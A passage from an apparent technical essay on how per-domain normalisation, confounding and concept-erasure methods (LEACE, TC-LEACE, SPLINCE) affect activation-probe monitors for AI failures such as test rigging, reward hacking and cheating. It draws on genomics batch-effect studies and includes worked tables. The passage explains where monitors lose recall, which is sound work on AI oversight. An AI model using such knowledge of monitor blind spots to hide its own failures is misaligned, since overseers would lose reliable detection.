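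Z-scores are a little less rigid than a quota because they preserve the shape of each domain's distribution. A domain with a few extreme scores can still produce more alerts than one without, though the difference is small in the example, where z-scoring flags 6.2% of runs in A and a quota flags 5%. A domain with a long tail of odd but benign runs can also produce extra false alarms under z-scoring, which a quota prevents.

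If reviewers can read only 50 runs from each domain, a quota that selects the 50 highest scores in each is a sensible way to look for failures, and it ensures that someone checks every domain. But the number of alerts is not evidence about the domain, because the quota sets it.

Any normalisation that gives every domain the same distribution of scores has this drawback. Suppose benign runs had one distribution of scores in every domain and failing runs had another. A domain with more failures would have more scores from the failing distribution, so its overall distribution would differ from those of other domains. When failure rates differ, the overall distributions can match only if benign and failing runs score alike, which makes the monitor useless, or if the same kind of run scores differently from domain to domain. He and colleagues prove a general version of this for edited embeddings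 and trace the conflict to research on fair classification.

### What the Bayes rule does instead

If an operator knows a domain's failure rate, probability theory gives the correct way to use it. Let p be the probability that a run fails, given its score and its domain. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of failure before seeing the score, π_d / (1 − π_d), by how much likelier the score is for a failing run than for a benign one. With normal noise of equal spread, taking logarithms gives

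log(p / (1 − p)) = (Δ/σ²)(s − a_d − Δ/2) + log(π_d / (1 − π_d))

The rule removes the offset a_d, as subtracting the benign mean does, and then adds the log-odds of the domain's failure rate. It therefore gives a run from a domain with many failures a higher probability of failure than an equally unusual run from a domain with few. Per-domain normalisation adjusts scores in the opposite direction, because it subtracts an extra π_dΔ from every run in the domain.

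The log-odds are −0.85 in domain A and −3.89 in domain B. The next table compares the z-scored monitor with the rule that flags a run when p exceeds 0.5. It gives each threshold as a distance above the domain's benign mean.

| Rule | Domain | Threshold above benign mean | Benign runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score above 1.645 | A | 2.83 | 0.2% | 20.3% |
| | B | 1.75 | 4.0% | 59.9% |
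| p above 0.5 | A | 1.42 | 7.7% | 71.8% |
| | B | 2.95 | 0.2% | 17.2% |

Z-scoring sets the highest threshold for flagging in the domain where the model fails most, whereas the Bayes rule sets it where the model fails least. Flagging when p exceeds 0.5 minimises the total number of errors, but missed failures and false alarms are rarely equally bad. A developer who thinks a missed failure is worse can lower the cut-off on p, either in every domain or only where a failure would do the most harm. For example, a recall of 17% in B might be tolerable if the failures are rigged unit tests but unacceptable if they are help with a bioweapon.

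The rule also needs a value for π_d, the domain's failure rate, which cannot be determined from the domain's mean score alone. Moderate errors in this value do limited damage, since doubling the odds of failure lowers the threshold in this example by 0.35, but a badly outdated rate is more dangerous. If the operator still assumed 2% in a domain where the true rate had risen to 30%, the monitor would catch 17% of failures there instead of 72%, and the operator might take the shortage of alerts as confirmation of the old rate. Where nobody has a trustworthy failure rate, subtracting only the benign mean is probably safer, since every domain then has the same threshold above its benign mean.

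### Pooled and within-domain AUROC

Normalisation does not change the AUROC within a domain, because the domain's runs stay in the same order. But when an evaluation pools several domains, many of the pairs that AUROC compares contain runs from different domains, and normalisation can change which run in such a pair scores higher.

He and colleagues write the pooled figure as a weighted average over the kinds of pair:

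AUROC = Σ ω_gh AUROC_gh

Here AUROC_gh compares failing runs from domain g with benign runs from domain h. The weight ω_gh is the share of failing runs that come from g times the share of benign runs that come from h. The table applies this to domains A and B, assuming equal numbers of runs from each.

| Failing run from | Benign run from | Share of pairs | Raw | Minus domain mean | z-score | Minus benign mean | Bayes rule |
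|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 39.1% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| A | B | 54.7% | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| B | A | 2.6% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| B | B | 3.6% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| All pairs | | 100% | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

More than half the pairs used to calculate pooled AUROC compare a failing run from A with a benign run from B, so these pairs have the most influence on the result. Z-scoring raises pooled AUROC from 0.77 to 0.86. Judged by that figure alone, z-scoring would look like a clear success, even though recall in A at the chosen threshold fell from 64% to 20%.

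Z-scoring can also lower the pooled figure. If A had the offset of 1.5 and B had none, the raw scores would have a pooled AUROC of 0.95, and z-scoring would lower it to 0.86. The probe would be no better or worse at telling failing runs from benign ones within either domain. The raw figure would be higher because 1.5 happens to be about the amount that the Bayes rule would add to the scores of runs from A.

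A high pooled AUROC may also come largely from differences between domains. A monitor that ignored the activations and assigned 1 to every run from A and 0 to every run from B would have an AUROC of 0.76 here, almost as high as the raw probe's. Reporting AUROC within each domain, along with recall and false positives at the threshold in use, avoids this problem.

For cross-domain pairs after mean subtraction, the formula of He and colleagues gives Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2) when the failing run comes from the domain with more failures, and Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2) when it comes from the other. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, β is the difference in failure rates, and Δ is measured in units of the noise's standard deviation. Setting β = 0.28 and Δ = 2 gives the 0.85 and 0.96 in the table. The researchers used the formula to predict losses for 85 pairs of attributes in embeddings of face photographs, and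 the predictions tracked the measured losses. That is evidence that the algebra holds for real embeddings, though not yet for a language model's activations.

### Which uses tolerate normalisation

None of these methods changes the ranking of runs within a domain, so a team that wants to read the most suspicious coding runs gets the same list from raw scores, z-scores and percentiles. Within-domain AUROC comparisons between probes also stay the same, because AUROC depends only on the ranking. A single threshold on z-scores can work across domains if failures are rare in all of them, because the mean and standard deviation then come almost entirely from benign runs.

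Normalisation shrinks the score differences between domains, which people need to see when deciding which domain needs more reviewers or whether to withdraw an agent from one kind of task. Average z-scores are useless for this comparison because every domain's average is zero by construction.

Failure rates matter for judging capabilities too. METR estimated how long a task, in human working time, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes.

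An operator can estimate a failure rate from alerts if the monitor's recall and false-positive rate are known. The share of runs flagged, f, equals π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate, so

π = (f − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

After the benign mean is subtracted, the monitor in the example flags 22.7% of runs in A and 6.2% in B. With a recall of 64% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the formula recovers the true failure rates of 30% and 2%. Applied to the alert rates after z-scoring, with the same recall and false-positive rate, it gives estimated failure rates of 2.1% for A and 0.2% for B.

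## When domain and failure label overlap

The examples so far assume the developer knows how much of a score comes from the domain and how much from failure. In practice, the developer has to estimate both from the same runs, which gets harder the more closely domain and failure label coincide. Statisticians call this overlap confounding.

### Balanced, unbalanced and complete designs

Suppose a developer has 100 labelled runs, 50 from coding and 50 from banking. Across both domains, 50 runs fail and 50 are benign. The table shows three ways the labels could be split between the domains.

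| Design | Coding, benign / failing | Banking, benign / failing | Effective sample size | Standard error of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 25 | 0.20 |
| Unbalanced | 45 / 5 | 5 / 45 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Complete overlap | 50 / 0 | 0 / 50 | 0 | undefined |

*Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* (Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig, 2015) gives the formula for the effective sample size, ν. If the domains may have different offsets, only comparisons within a domain carry information about Δ. A domain with n₀ benign and n₁ failing runs contributes 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) to ν, and a domain with only benign or only failing runs contributes nothing. The standard error of Δ is σ/√ν, where ν is the sum over domains and σ = 1 in the table.

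A design matrix shows why the effects of domain and failure can't be separated when the two overlap completely. It has one row for each run and one column for each effect in the model. Below are the domain and failure columns for four runs under each design.

| Run | Balanced: failing | Balanced: banking | Complete: failing | Complete: banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
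| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let g be the amount by which banking raises the score. In the balanced design, subtracting run 1's score from run 2's gives an estimate of Δ, and subtracting it from run 3's gives an estimate of g. In the complete design the two columns are identical, so the data determine only the sum Δ + g. If coding runs average 0 and banking runs average 3, then Δ = 3 with g = 0 fits as well as Δ = 0 with g = 3. More runs of the same kind would not separate Δ from g, because they would only repeat the same two rows.

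The same problem arises in a new domain without labels. With Δ = 2, a domain with an offset of 0 and 30% failures has the same mean score, 0.6, as a domain with an offset of 0.6 and no failures. Failures also widen the spread of scores, but the scores in a domain without failures could vary just as much. In principle, any set of scores could come from a domain where every run is benign. Ruling that out requires either some labels or an assumption about how benign scores are distributed.

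### Why protecting the label exaggerates confidence

As Nygaard and colleagues warn, protecting the group difference while cleaning the data makes later tests too confident if the design is unbalanced.

In the unbalanced design above, suppose the estimate of banking's offset is too high by e. Subtracting it lowers all 50 banking runs by an extra e. Those runs include 45 of the 50 failing runs but only 5 of the 50 benign ones, so the gap between the failing and benign averages shrinks by 0.8e. (If e is negative, the gap grows.) In a balanced design, the error moves both averages equally, so the gap doesn't change.

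A test that treats the cleaned runs as 100 independent measurements ignores this error. It uses a sample size of 25 instead of the effective size of 9, so its standard error is 0.20 when the true one is 0.33. If failure had no effect on the score, the test would give about 24% false positives instead of the intended 5%. Collecting ten times as many runs in the same proportions wouldn't lower that rate, because both sample sizes would grow tenfold.

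To demonstrate the problem, Nygaard and colleagues took the worked example from the ComBat software's user guide, kept its batches and groups, and replaced the gene expression values with random numbers. The test statistics were still inflated. In a second simulation, the inflation was about the same with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples.

They also reanalysed a comparison of Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug, with a generic version. The 34 samples of one drug and 11 of the other were spread over 17 batches, and several batches contained only one of the two drugs. Using ComBat with the treatment protected, they found 2,011 genes that differed between the drugs, at a 5% false discovery rate (the expected share of findings that are false). When they instead included the batch in the final model, they found 11 genes.

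A second reanalysis, of data from the original ComBat paper, is harder to interpret. The number of significant measurements fell from 1,003 to 377, but the three batches were only mildly imbalanced, with treated-to-control ratios of 6 to 2, 3 to 4 and 9 to 6. By the formula above, the effective sample size is about 95% of the nominal one, so the imbalance should change the results only slightly. Much of the drop probably has another cause, such as ComBat's adjustment of each batch's spread.

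Li and colleagues offer a repair called ComBat+Cor, which has three steps:

1. Run ComBat as usual.
2. Use the design matrix to calculate how strongly the correction has correlated the samples with one another. This correlation matrix has no inverse, so the method adds a little artificial noise to it.
3. Estimate the group effect by generalised least squares, a form of regression that allows for correlated data.

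They tested it on simulated data with the layout of a real bladder cancer study. The study's five batches had 11/0, 14/4, 0/4, 0/5 and 15/4 cancer/control samples, so 20 of the 57 samples came from batches with only one group. Of the 20,000 simulated genes, 2,000 truly differed between cancer and control. The table shows the results for small batch effects, using tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate.

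| Method | False positives, unbalanced | True differences found, unbalanced | False positives, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.3% | 97.3% | 0.9% |
| Batch included in the final model | 5.1% | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ComBat | 18.3% | 99.6% | 6.8% |
| ComBat+Cor | 4.8% | 98.6% | 4.0% |

The effective sample size in this design is 53% of the nominal one, which alone would give ComBat a false-positive rate of about 15%. In simulations where the batches differed in mean but not in spread, the rate was 14.6% for small shifts and 15.5% for large ones. The problem is worse for a list of findings than for a single test. At a nominal false discovery rate of 5%, 39.4% of the genes ComBat selected were false positives, compared with 3.7% for ComBat+Cor.

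When the batches differed greatly in spread, ComBat's false-positive rate was already below 5%, and ComBat+Cor's extra step mostly made the test miss more true differences. The step also adds no information about the group effect, so it cannot help when the overlap is complete. The warning applies most directly to monitor developers who clean the activations first and then test thousands of coordinates, or dozens of layers, for a difference between failing and benign runs. Including the domain in that final test is simpler than using ComBat+Cor and works about as well in the table.

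### Cross-validation under confounding

Developers usually judge a probe by its accuracy, which they often estimate by cross-validation. They train the probe on most of the data, test it on the rest, and repeat until every run has been in the test set once. This protects against a probe that memorises individual runs but not against confounding, because the training and test sets contain the same association between domain and label.

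Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, measured how large the resulting error can be. They randomly assigned samples from a real gene-expression dataset to two groups, so that no classifier could do better than chance on new data. They then added a batch effect with four degrees of confounding, from none to complete, and trained four kinds of classifier, including logistic regression. On independent data without the batch effect, the average error rate stayed close to 50% at every degree of confounding. The cross-validated error was also about 50% when batch and group were unrelated, but it fell as confounding increased and reached zero when confounding was complete, because the classifiers had learned to recognise the batch.

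Even after ComBat was run, cross-validation still overestimated the classifiers' performance when confounding was intermediate or strong. Soneson and colleagues had set ComBat to preserve the group difference, so it also kept the part of the batch effect that looked like a group difference.

When the overlap was complete, they could not protect the group, because group and batch were the same variable. ComBat then made the two groups' averages equal for every gene, and the cross-validated error often rose far above 50%. This happens because the averages are equal over the whole dataset. If group 2 is 0.1 higher in four of five equal parts, it must be 0.4 lower in the fifth. A classifier trained on the four parts will therefore tend to swap the two groups in the fifth. Fitting the correction on the training parts alone would avoid this artefact, but it would not separate group from batch.

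When some genes truly differed between the groups and the confounding was mild, removing the batch effect gave more accurate classifiers, and cross-validation estimated their accuracy well. Soneson and colleagues conclude that correction is worthwhile in such cases but cannot make up for a bad experimental design.

### Two disputes over published findings

In 2014 the Mouse ENCODE Consortium reported that gene activity in human and mouse tissues clusters mainly by species. A mouse liver, for example, would resemble other mouse tissues more than it resembles a human liver. This surprising result raised doubts about the mouse as a model for human biology.

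Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, used machine identifiers in the raw files to work out that the consortium had processed its 26 samples in five sequencing batches, only one of which contained both species. After they applied ComBat, the samples clustered mainly by tissue. None of the five largest patterns of variation still separated the species, but the sixth, which accounted for 6% of the variation, did.

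Because batch and species overlapped almost completely, removing the batch effect also removed most of any real species effect, as Gilad and Mizrahi-Man acknowledge. The result therefore doesn't prove that tissue matters more than species, and they call the original conclusion "unwarranted, not wrong". Better evidence comes from a later analysis, described in *A guide to translation of research results from model organisms to human* (2016), which combined four studies, including the disputed one, and found strong clustering by tissue.

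In the second case, normalisation seems to have created a signal. Poore and colleagues (2020) reported that traces of microbial DNA in 17,625 samples could distinguish cancer types very accurately. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, found two major errors in that work. Poore and colleagues had counted millions of fragments of human DNA as bacterial, and they had introduced another error when they normalised the counts to remove batch effects.

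For example, none of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer contained any trace of the virus *Hepandensovirus*. Yet after normalisation, 71 of them had the same value for it, 3.078874655, and only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low. A classifier could therefore use the normalised value to identify this cancer, even though the virus was absent.

Gihawi and colleagues then selected 12,803 tumour samples and 66 groups of microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data contained nothing a classifier could learn from. But when they used the original study's code to train classifiers on the normalised values, the median sensitivity across 32 cancer types was 0.94 and the median specificity was 0.90. For 14 of those types, the classifiers did at least as well as the published ones.

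They could not establish exactly where the normalisation went wrong, but they suggest that information about cancer type may have leaked in because the method was supervised, which means it used known properties of each sample to decide what to preserve. Poore's team defended its broader conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024), pointing to validation in an independent group of patients. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (2024) reports that the 2020 paper has been retracted and that most of its counts were greatly inflated, often more than a thousandfold. Even if tumours do contain microbes, a classifier that works on zeros is not detecting them.

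A developer could make the same mistake by normalising activations with the failure label protected and then testing a probe on the result. Each test run's label would have helped determine its normalised activation, so the probe might look excellent in testing and then fail in deployment, where no labels are available for the normalisation.

### Probes that learn the domain

Confounding in the training data can also change the probe itself. Consider the direction w of a difference-in-means probe. Let v be the shift that failure causes, and let D be the difference between the average benign activations in banking and coding. If a share q₁ of the failing runs and a share q₀ of the benign runs come from banking, then

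w = v + (q₁ − q₀)D

In a balanced design, q₁ equals q₀, so the probe's direction includes none of the difference between the domains. In the unbalanced design above, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, so it includes 80% of that difference. The next table shows the effect when v has length 2, D has length 3, the two are perpendicular, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The middle columns are in units of the standard deviation of the noise in the score.

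| Training design | Gap between the domains' benign means | Separation Δ | AUROC within each domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Unbalanced | 2.30 | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| Complete overlap | 2.50 | 1.11 | 0.78 |

With the unbalanced design, an average benign banking run scores higher than an average failing coding run. The confounded training data created this domain offset, which the balanced probe does not have. Subtracting each domain's benign mean would remove the offset but not restore the AUROC, because the probe would still give weight to D, which contains only noise within a domain. Logistic regression would also give weight to D, since domain predicts the label in the unbalanced training data.

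Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a clear case of this overlap in probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. The two differ in format as well as purpose, since benchmark questions tend to follow rigid templates such as multiple choice. The label is whether the prompt is a test, and the format corresponds to the domain.

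Devbunova trained a standard probe of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, matching the two sets of prompts for length. She then tested it on prompts that broke the link between purpose and format, and compared it with a "paired" probe trained on both formats for each label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
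| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe had learned the format. It classified almost every rewritten user request as a test and missed every conversational test prompt. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone without a template had almost no effect, so formal language was not the cause.

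The paired probe did far better, but this doesn't prove that it had learned to recognise tests. Every user request, rewritten or not, came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations, and every test prompt came from somewhere else. The conversational test prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from another dataset, which Devbunova describes as a proxy. Pairing balanced the format across the labels but left the source completely confounded with them. Because the paired probe was evaluated on data from the same sources as its training data, it could have scored well by recognising the source.

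Complete overlap also affects what we can conclude from a correction. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes that distinguished three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after they residualised the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, which means they used regression to predict the data from these variables and kept only what the regression failed to predict.

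However, each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so the source dataset determined the label. Removing information about the dataset would probably have reduced a linear probe to chance even if the model represented the three types differently. Sahoo and colleagues have stronger evidence for their conclusion from a separate experiment, in which they pushed activations along the directions the probe had found and saw no clear effect on the type of reasoning compared with random directions.

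Regression is more informative when the overlap is partial. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's reasoning on a mathematics problem would end in a correct answer. Its AUROC was 0.814 on a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.809 on an 8-billion-parameter model. They then regressed five variables out of the probe's score: reasoning length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length, and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC fell to 0.729 and 0.722.

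The probe therefore lost just over a quarter of its advantage over chance. But models fail more often on hard problems, and regressing difficulty out of the score without accounting for the label removes some of that real signal, just as subtracting a domain's whole mean does. The adjusted figures may so understate how well the probe detects failures at a given difficulty. Comparing the probe with a text-based classifier avoids this problem. That classifier used only features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work, and reached 0.778 and 0.773. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that the probe would need to beat this baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations, and it fell short of that margin on both models.

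### Balancing the data before training

A genomics laboratory can avoid most of these problems by spreading each group evenly across its batches, as Nygaard and colleagues mainly advise. *Propensity scores as a novel method to guide sample allocation* (Carry, Vigers and colleagues, 2023) shows that careful allocation can beat randomisation. It simulates a study of 30 cases and 30 controls who also differed in age and blood sugar. The method uses such variables to estimate each person's probability of being a case, then allocates people so that the average probability is as similar as possible across batches.

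For each simulated study, they recorded the largest error in the estimated case–control difference among 10,000 genes. It averaged 0.17 with their method and 0.31 with random allocation. After ComBat correction, the averages were 0.18 and 0.32, so correcting the data did not make up for the poorer allocation.

A monitor's developer cannot assign runs to domains in this way, but can choose which runs to train on. The aim is the same ratio of failing to benign runs in every domain. In the example with two domains, there are three ways to get there:

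- Collecting new runs until each domain has 25 of each kind gives an effective sample size of 25.
- Keeping the 100 unbalanced runs and counting each of the ten rarer ones nine times gives 9.
- Discarding runs until each domain has five of each kind gives 5.

All three make q₁ equal to q₀, which removes the domain from the difference-in-means direction. Weighting is better than discarding, but neither replaces the missing runs. The same approach works for length, format, difficulty and source, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five domains, three lengths and two formats make 30 combinations, and each needs both failing and benign runs. One way to keep this manageable is to use a single summary number, like that of Carry and colleagues.

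When a domain has too few natural failures, a developer can produce some by instructing the model to misbehave. But if every failing run in banking begins with such an instruction and no benign run does, the probe can learn to detect the instruction rather than the misbehavior. Giving the benign runs an equally unusual but harmless instruction would reduce this risk.

Balanced training data also have an artificial failure rate, so the developer must still set the threshold using data that resemble deployment. Some domains have no failures to balance against benign runs. For example, if a coding agent cannot edit its tests, no run in that domain can contain test rigging. The developer can still estimate the domain's offset from benign runs, but must estimate Δ from other domains and assume that failure would look the same in this one.

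## Removing domain information from the activations themselves

Balancing the training data keeps the domain out of the probe's direction. When there are too few runs to balance, a developer can instead try to remove domain information from the activations before training the probe. Unlike adjusting the finished score, this can change the direction the probe learns, and so how it ranks runs within a domain. But it can also remove the safety signal.

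### Normalising contrast pairs

Burns and colleagues (2022) normalised activations as part of Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for finding, without labels, what a language model represents as true. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains that CCS turns each question into a contrast pair. For a film review, one text ends by calling the review "positive" and the other by calling it "negative". CCS then looks for a direction in the activations that gives each text a probability of being true, such that the two probabilities add up to one and are not both near a half.

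The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, which has nothing to do with truth. Burns and colleagues therefore normalised the "positive" and "negative" halves of the dataset separately, subtracting each half's mean activation and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes whatever all the texts in a half have in common but leaves the truth signal, because "positive" is right for some reviews and wrong for others.

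This step does not remove every distraction. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) appended one of two random words to each prompt, and CCS often learned to detect the word. To address this, Laurito and colleagues averaged the two activations in each pair, grouped similar averages into clusters, and normalised each half of the pairs separately within each cluster. Every pair contains one true text and one false one, so averaging should cancel most of the truth signal, and the clusters should reflect wording or topic.

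On the random-word test with Mistral-7B, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77. It raised the accuracy of a simpler method, which uses the direction of greatest variation, from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe trained on labels reached 0.94. When the prompts instead included a fictional expert's opinion, CCS rose from 0.56 to 0.77, but the simpler method barely improved. On a dataset with no added distraction, clustering made no real difference. The researchers used cluster normalisation only in training and normalised the test data as a whole, so the gains came from a better probe direction.

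Contrast pairs do not remove the problem of unequal rates. Suppose "positive" is the right answer for a share π of the reviews in a cluster and, because of the truth signal, the difference between a pair's two activations is f for those reviews and −f for the rest. The cluster's mean difference is then (2π − 1)f. Subtracting it moves the positive reviews to 2(1 − π)f and the rest to −2πf. With π = 0.5 these values are f and −f, but with π = 0.9 they are 0.2f and −1.8f, so a little noise can push many positive reviews below zero. Monitors also rarely have contrast pairs, because an agent's run has no natural counterpart that differs only in the failure.

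### LEACE and per-domain mean subtraction

A more general method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), edits activations so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen attribute from them better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean activation. The proof that equal means are sufficient uses the fact that, with any convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing each activation with its class mean cannot increase a linear classifier's average loss. If the class means are equal, the classifier then gives every run the same output, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier did on the original activations.

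Many edits make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, among edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean activation. The matrix W "whitens" the activations, which means that it rescales them to have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. With only two domains, the formula simplifies to

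r(x) = x − t(x)δ, where t(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The vector δ is the difference between the domains' mean activations, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE estimates how far the run lies towards one domain or the other, t(x), from the activation alone, and subtracts t(x)δ from the activation. It therefore needs domain labels for fitting but not at deployment.

*LEACE* removed gender from a language model's embeddings of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession from the edited embeddings. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap in recall between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but also widened the gap to 0.158. Giving men and women the same mean embedding over the whole dataset evidently left differences between them within professions, which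 the new classifier could use.

If the domain of every run is known, an even smaller edit is enough. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* derives it as

x′ = x + Σ_xz Σ_zz⁺ (E[z] − z)

where z holds the run's domain label, Σ_xz is the covariance between activations and labels, and Σ_zz is the covariance of the labels. This is the residual from a regression of the activations on the domain labels, plus a constant that keeps the overall mean the same. Suppose z has one column per domain, containing a 1 for runs from that domain and a 0 for all others. The regression's best prediction for a run in domain d is then the domain's mean activation M_d, so

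x′ = x − M_d + μ

The oracle version of LEACE therefore subtracts each domain's mean activation. For a fixed linear probe, this is equivalent to subtracting each domain's mean score, so the points below about equal domain means also apply to score normalisation.

EleutherAI warns that the oracle version of LEACE can make the attribute easier for a nonlinear classifier to detect. Suppose an activation coordinate takes only whole-number values, with a mean of 0 in one domain and 0.3 in the other. Subtracting the means leaves whole numbers in the first domain and decimals in the second, so any single value reveals the domain. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that deep networks trained on data edited by the oracle version often detected the attribute better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information this way because it applies the same formula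 to every run, whatever its label.

### Why unequal failure rates rule out equal means

Suppose a correction has worked perfectly, so that benign runs have the same mean activation m in domains A and B, and failure adds the same vector v in both. With failure rates π_A and π_B, the overall means are

M_A = m + π_A v

M_B = m + π_B v

M_A − M_B = (π_A − π_B)v

If failure rates differ between domains, the overall means can be equal only if v is zero, which would mean the activations contain no linear signal of failure. A method that forces the overall means to be equal must therefore either destroy that signal or give the same kind of run different mean activations in different domains.

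He and colleagues prove this for every linear score. Their more general proof, mentioned earlier, covers methods that make the activations completely independent of the domain, so using a more powerful eraser for the same purpose does not avoid the conflict.

They propose a variant, TC-LEACE (for task-conditional), that equalises the domain means separately among benign runs and among failing runs, rather than across all runs. It uses the LEACE formula, but P projects onto two whitened directions, one that separates the domains among benign runs and one that separates them among failing runs. The overall means can still differ by (π_A − π_B)v, as they should. Fitting TC-LEACE requires runs with both labels, including failures from each domain, but applying it requires neither label.

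He and colleagues tested both methods on image embeddings, not on a language model's activations. Their most realistic test used 19,237 chest X-rays. The label was whether the X-ray showed a collapsed lung, and the attribute to remove was whether it showed a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

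| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Same probe, images without a tube only | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUROC by 0.176 and TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042, although both made the tube about equally hard to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. Nearly three-quarters of LEACE's loss came from comparisons between images with a tube and images without one. Neither method lowered the neural network's AUROC much, because LEACE limits only the information that linear classifiers can use.

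The researchers also tried regressing the embeddings on the presence of a tube and subtracting the fitted part, which is the same as subtracting each domain's mean. Among images with the same diagnosis, this raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube by 0.066 to 0.142 across three embedding models. The algebra points to one possible reason. If D is the original difference between images with and without a tube at the same diagnosis, their overall means differ by D + 0.77v. Subtracting the means therefore replaces D with −0.77v, which lies along the direction used for the diagnosis.

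TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE depends heavily on the size of the gap in rates. In the most strongly associated third of the 85 earlier pairs of face attributes, the gap averaged about 23 percentage points. There, LEACE lowered linear probes' scores by 0.031 to 0.039 through comparisons between groups, and TC-LEACE avoided about two-thirds of that loss. In the most weakly associated third, TC-LEACE was very slightly worse than LEACE, and its average advantage over all the pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Domains with failure rates of 30% and 2% are closer to the strongly associated face pairs, while BAITBENCH's tasks, whose hacking rates ranged from 16% to 83%, are closer to the X-rays.

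TC-LEACE is in principle the better choice when failure rates differ widely across domains, but a developer may not have enough data to fit it. Even with thousands of X-rays, the researchers had only about 100 images with a tube and no collapsed lung for fitting each eraser, so TC-LEACE's guarantee held only approximately on new images. For a safety monitor, the smallest group would often be failing runs in a domain where the model rarely fails.

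### Preserving the covariance with the label

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) takes a different approach with a method called SPLINCE. If the edit multiplies the activations by a matrix A, LEACE requires

AΣ_xz = 0

where z is the domain. SPLINCE adds the condition

AΣ_xy = Σ_xy

where y is the failure label. The edit then removes the covariance with the domain and keeps the covariance with failure exactly as it was. This is possible unless the two covariances point along the same line.

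The extra condition helps a developer who wants to keep an existing linear probe, because it preserves the probe's average score gap between failing and benign examples, pooled over all domains. It does not resolve the conflict, because SPLINCE still gives every domain the same overall mean, and unequal failure rates then force the domains to differ within at least one label. He and colleagues point out that LEACE and SPLINCE discard the same direction when there are two domains. A linear probe retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either method. On the X-rays, retrained linear probes differed by at most 0.009 AUROC between the two methods.

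### A lower bound on the error

Some methods try to give activations the same distribution in every domain, not just the same mean. If they succeed, a monitor that sees only the activations must flag the same share p of runs in each domain. With failure rates of 30% in domain A and 2% in domain B, its error rate is at least |0.30 − p| in A and at least |p − 0.02| in B. The two error rates add up to at least 0.28. A monitor that flags nothing would have a total of 0.32.

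A monitor can reach the bound of 0.28, but with the same drawback as an equal alert quota. If it flags 30% of runs in each domain, it raises false alarms on at least 28% of the runs in B. If it flags 2% in each, it misses at least 28 of the 30 failures in every 100 runs from A.

Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that also covers imperfect matching:

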